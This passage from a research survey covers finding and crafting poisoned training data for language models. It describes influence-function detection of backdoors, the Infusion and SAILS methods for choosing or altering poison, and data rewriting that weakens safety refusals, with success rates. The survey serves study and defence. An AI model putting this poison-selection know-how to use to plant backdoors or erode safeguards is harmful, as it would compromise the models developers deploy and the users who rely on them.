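Jiawei Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, looked for poisoned examples by reversing the meaning of test sentences and checking whether each training example's influence reversed too. An ordinary positive review in the training data should make a positive label more likely for a similar test sentence, and less likely once that sentence is negated. A poisoned example should have a strong influence that doesn't reverse, because it taught the model to respond to the trigger rather than the meaning.

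Li replaced people's names with "James Bond" in 1,000 of 50,000 training examples, labelled those examples positive, and fine-tuned a small text model. With one way of reversing sentences, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Between 2% and 3.3% of the data in these experiments was poisoned, so random flagging would have done almost as well. The test also used the 100 test sentences richest in words from the poison, which nobody could have selected without knowing the trigger.

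A later version used six transformations, including negations, paraphrases and reordered clauses, on a set of 1,000 examples, about 33 of them poisoned. Flagging the 50 examples whose influence varied most across the transformations caught all the poisoned examples, along with 17 clean ones. A stricter rule, which required different kinds of transformation to agree, caught 30 of the 33 and flagged no clean examples.

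The results are promising, but it is unclear why the method works. The first version assumes that the influence of poisoned examples stays the same when the sentence changes, while the more successful version assumes that it varies more than the influence of clean examples. An investigator would also have to guess how many examples to flag. On TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, a simpler rule based on influence scores alone had a precision of 5.9% when 5% of the data was poisoned. Li did not run the six transformations on that model because they needed too much memory.

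Li also checked the method by retraining without the 50 flagged examples. The share of positive answers returned to the clean model's level, though the poison had raised it only slightly, from 62.1% to 64.4% across 32 tasks.

In a second experiment, Li poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, so that a trigger produced a fixed sentence. The method's top 100 contained only 15 poisoned problems, yet removing them eliminated the sentence completely, even though about 60 poisoned problems must have stayed in the data. The 15 may have been the most important ones, or the backdoor may simply have failed to form in the new training run. Removing 100 random problems would have helped distinguish these explanations.

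Delta-Influence, a related method that looks for shifts in influence after transforming the data, has been tested only on image classifiers. Another possibility is to compare the internal features of two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both, so features that exist in only one of them stand out. Kowal and colleagues report that they found training data with a hidden trigger by measuring influence on such features, without knowing about the backdoor. Investigators would then not have to guess the trait in advance, but they would still have to work out which new features are harmful.

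### Cheaper substitutes and how far they agree

Comparing words or meanings takes far less computation than computing gradients, but each substitute misses some kinds of poison.

| Substitute | What it requires | Poison it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, such as BM25 | The training text | Anything worded differently from the bad output |
| Text embeddings | The training text and a general-purpose embedding model | Examples that differ from clean ones in effect but not in meaning |
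| Hidden states | The model's parameters and one pass over the data | Examples far from the bad output in subject, such as mathematical errors that lead to cruel answers |
| Trained encoders | An encoder trained for attribution | Kinds of poison absent from the encoder's training |

*Influcoder* (2026) is an example of a trained encoder. An encoder that learns from another method's influence scores can make those scores much faster to compute, but it also tends to copy that method's mistakes. Neither word overlap nor an ordinary embedding could have connected Clarke and colleagues' number lists with answers in German.

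A smaller model can also score training data in place of a large one. Coalson and colleagues scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours with their 160-million-parameter model, compared with 145 hours with a model of about a billion parameters and no other shortcuts. The smaller model worked about as well for reducing toxicity, though a small model may never learn a complicated backdoor.

Using a method that needs little compute to shortlist documents for one that needs more is risky, because Schoenegger and Roth found low agreement between families of methods. When they ranked 1,000 documents for each fine-tuned model, the rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. In another test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods.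 The only pairing between families to exceed 65% was word overlap with embeddings.

Two methods can put different documents first even when accuracy on this test is high. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a ranking in exactly the reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a shortlisting method from the same family as the method that will rank the shortlist. For some queries, Grosse and colleagues selected documents by shared words before computing influence. These methods are from different families, so the selection could have discarded documents that would have ranked near the top.

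They did not measure which family finds the most poison, but low agreement is a reason to search with several methods separately and combine the results. If two methods each find 70% of the poisoned documents and their misses are independent, together they find

$$1-0.3\times0.3=91\%$$

The combined list also includes both methods' false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 0.1% of 100 million clean documents and the two methods rarely flag the same ones, the investigator has nearly 200,000 harmless documents to read or delete.

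## Using influence estimates to choose or alter poison

If influence scores are accurate, an attacker can use them before training to find the examples that would do the most harm. Such attempts also test attribution more strictly than random removals do. Random-removal tests add up thousands of scores, so many errors cancel, whereas an attacker uses only the highest scores, which tend to include examples whose effect the method has overestimated.

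### Altering existing documents

Replacing a document $m$ with an altered version $m'$ is the same as removing one document and adding another. The influence formula therefore predicts a change in the query of

$$\mathcal I(m')-\mathcal I(m)$$

In the word-count model, replacing one "Paris" with "Rome" should change the loss on "Rome" by $-0.4-0.1=-0.5$. The true change is −0.405, because the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The estimate gets the direction right and overstates the size by about a quarter.

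In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to neural networks. They used EK-FAC to select training examples and to estimate which small changes to them would have the most effect. They first tried to make a ten-class image classifier assign one test image to a class they had chosen. In each of 2,000 experiments, they altered 100 of the 45,000 training images (0.2%) too slightly for a person to see, then repeated the last of ten passes through the data.

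The chosen class became more probable in every experiment, by 23 percentage points on average. It was the classifier's top choice in 37% of cases, up from 10%. The starting figure was 10% because the experiments tried all ten classes for each test image, and the classifier already preferred one of them. In the other 1,800 cases, the attack made the chosen class the top choice 547 times, or about 30%.

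The influence estimates contributed to this result. Random noise of the same strength did almost nothing, and altering randomly selected images worked much less well. Rosser and colleagues call the attack competitive with a simple baseline that inserts mislabeled copies of the test image. The attack did better than one copy and sometimes matched 100, but 100 copies usually worked better. Its effect generally weakened when they repeated more of the training, and a real victim would train on the altered data from the start.

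The evidence on language is much weaker. Rosser and colleagues tested a model with 4.8 million parameters that had learned a simple letter-shifting cipher. They altered the model's internal representation of 100 training examples, which a real attacker could not do by editing text. In the case they show in detail, the wrong cipher they targeted gained more probability than any other, but the model still strongly preferred the right one. The attack worked best where the model already gave the wrong answer some probability, so it mostly amplified existing tendencies.

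The other experiment used ordinary text. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million parameters on 2.1 million children's stories, then altered about a tenth of the tokens in 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. They wanted the model to predict the wrong animal, such as "cat" where the story called for "bee". The target animal gained more probability than eight other animals did, but it became more likely than the correct one at only 0.1% of positions. They conclude there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

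Influence estimates may still be useful for text despite these failures. The language experiment used a larger model, much more data and less accurate influence estimates than the image experiment. Text is also harder to alter slightly, because a word can't change by 1% as a pixel can.

### Scores that find the right examples for the wrong reason

An influence score can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing an example and still identify an example worth changing. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to estimate which 2.5% of training examples most influenced whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the model's behaviour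 far more than rewriting the answers in random examples.

Luo and colleagues then tried to weaken a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal of harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a safety test on which higher scores are better. It scored 0.63 after they rewrote random examples, and 0.42 after they rewrote the examples that influence functions had identified as most helpful to refusal. On another test, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting influential ones (0.35 and 0.33). Choosing examples by influence therefore helped the attack on some measures, but much of the damage came from the rewriting itself.

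Exact influence can be a far better guide than the usual approximations. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator with metagradients, which measure exact influence, as its reward. The generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a QR code in the model's weights. The method failed when they computed the metagradients for plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. With a single training step, that version reduces to a dot product of gradients, the simplest influence estimate. The QR code was a harmless test of precision, but the result suggests that an attacker who can differentiate through a model's training could use ordinary-looking text to make very specific changes to the model.

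### Choosing which examples to poison

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied the simpler decision of which prompts to poison. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger, the planted answer and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which prompts they chose from a pool of 800 or 900. In three backdoor tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice.

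They compared random choice with 14 to 19 influence-based scores per test and with their own method, SAILS. SAILS fine-tunes the model on many trial sets of poison and trains a small text model to predict how well a whole set will work. It then checks the most promising sets with real fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates for the smaller version of the tests, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones. "Trial runs" is the number of times each method fine-tuned and tested the model before choosing a set.

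| Method | Trial runs | Refusing harmless requests | Giving a destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | – | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Influence function | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK with hidden states | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| TRAK with hidden states | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
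| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

Influence-based selection beat the average random set on the first two backdoors, but TRAK and the influence function failed completely on the third. Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beat the strongest influence methods by 30 percentage points, but SAILS had 1,500 trial runs and the influence methods had 10. With 1,500 runs each, its lead over TRAK with hidden states is 21 points. With that many runs, TRAK's ranking was on average no better than trying random sets and keeping the best. The ranking did help on SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, where it reached 54% compared with about 45% for random search.

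Part of the problem was that TRAK estimated the effects of single examples poorly. Muhamed and colleagues measured each candidate's effect by fine-tuning on it alone, then compared the results with TRAK's ranking. The rank correlations were 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17 for the three backdoors, and TRAK never ranked the strongest example first.

Correct scores for single examples would not have been enough either, because the effect of a set was not the sum of its examples' effects. For the refusal backdoor, the best set built one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Combining the four individually strongest examples gave only 49%, and four copies of the single strongest gave 0%.

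Searching a larger pool for high-scoring examples sometimes made the attack worse. When the pool for SmolLM grew from 900 to 50,000 candidates, the TRAK scores of the selected sets rose, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. Random error explains some of this, because a larger pool produces higher top scores even if its examples are no better. If every candidate had the same true effect and the errors had a standard deviation of 1, the top score would be about 3.2 above average in a pool of 900 and about 4.2 above in a pool of 50,000. But such error would leave the success rate flat, so the fall suggests that the highest-scoring examples were actually weaker or worked badly together.

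The experiment is a limited test of attribution. Its TRAK scores came from single models, whereas Park and colleagues average over several, and it did not include exact metagradients. An attacker also has to score examples before the victim trains on them, while an investigator can take gradients from a model that already has the backdoor. The results therefore count more against using these scores to predict an attack than against using them to trace one.

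The range from 3% to 80% also depends on the amount of poison. Muhamed and colleagues used the fewest examples with which the attack worked at all, and the choice of examples is likely to matter most when there are so few. An attacker who can add more poison may not need to choose it as carefully.

### What the attacker must know

The methods differ widely in the access they require.

| Approach | Access to the model | Knowledge of the training data | Knowledge of the training recipe |
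|---|---|---|---|
| Exact metagradients | Starting parameters | The whole training set | Complete |
| Infusion | Parameters of the same or a similar model | A representative sample, plus the ability to edit documents already in the corpus | Approximate |
| TRAK or influence functions | Parameters and gradients | Some clean examples | Approximate |
| SAILS | Permission to fine-tune and test it | Clean data like the victim's | Approximate |
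| Simple poison | None | None | None |

The first row describes an attacker who has the full training set and the victim's learning algorithm, as Engstrom and colleagues assume in their poisoning experiment, but few outsiders have either. SAILS does not need access to the model's parameters, so it also works through a company's fine-tuning service. With Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, Muhamed and colleagues reached a success rate of 72% with two poisoned examples among 202, while random pairs averaged 16%.

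An attacker without access to the victim's model could prepare the poison on another one. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) found that poison optimised against one learning algorithm can also work against another. More recent evidence is mixed. Images that Rosser and colleagues altered for one type of classifier sometimes fooled another, but the effect was weak and varied between classes. Muhamed and colleagues took sets that SAILS had chosen for Llama-3-8B and tested them on nine other models. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random ones in 16 of 27 comparisons, which is little better than chance.

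TRAK scores did not transfer predictably between models. Muhamed and colleagues computed the scores on ten models and tested each selection on all ten. In thirty comparisons, a model's own scores never produced the strongest attack on it. They would have done so about three times by chance, so this is mild evidence that a model's own scores gave no special advantage.

### Why simple poison may be the greater threat

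Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents that they had not optimised. An attacker using this method needs only a place to publish text that a developer will collect. An attacker using Infusion instead has to alter particular documents, and those with the best scores will mostly be on websites that someone else controls.

Optimised poison may also fail when training differs from what the attacker expected. Muhamed and colleagues chose their poison sets using training in which every step averages over the whole dataset. When they doubled the clean data, the success rate fell to 0%. With ordinary small-batch training, the attack still reached 71% in some runs, perhaps because a poisoned example has more influence in a small batch. Doubling the clean data is therefore not a reliable defence.

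Stealth is the main reason to optimise poison. A document altered by Infusion doesn't have to contain the behaviour it is meant to cause, so a filter that looks for toxic or false text could miss it. Rosser and colleagues did not test Infusion against real filters, and replacing a tenth of a story's tokens could make the text look odd. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their sets against active defences.

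### Estimating the worst case before training

A developer who tests a defence using randomly chosen poison may badly underestimate the danger. For the refusal backdoor, random sets of poisoned examples succeeded 4% of the time on average, while a well-chosen set of the same size succeeded 72% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues therefore argue that any claim about a system's vulnerability should state how extensively the simulated attacker searched for effective poison.

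A developer can run such a search on a small version of the planned fine-tuning. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, SAILS learned from short runs on little data and then picked sets for longer runs with more data. Those sets succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 52% for a random search with the same amount of computing. One search of 1,500 short runs took about 76 GPU-hours, which most companies that fine-tune models can afford. The result is a lower bound because a better search might find a stronger attack.

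Influence scores alone can't provide an upper bound, because adding up the highest scores in a dataset ignores interactions between examples. A low total doesn't mean the data are safe. The scores can still point to risky examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used each example's influence on its own loss to pick out unusual but harmless-looking data, and fine-tuning on those data severely weakened a model's safety. Reddy and colleagues used gradient scores defensively to filter Tulu 3.

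Removing the examples with the worst influence scores may still leave much of the danger. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on just 100 harmless examples, selected because their gradients showed the least conflict. Attacks on those models still succeeded more than 52% of the time. Developers who filter a dataset by influence should still test the safety of the model trained on it.
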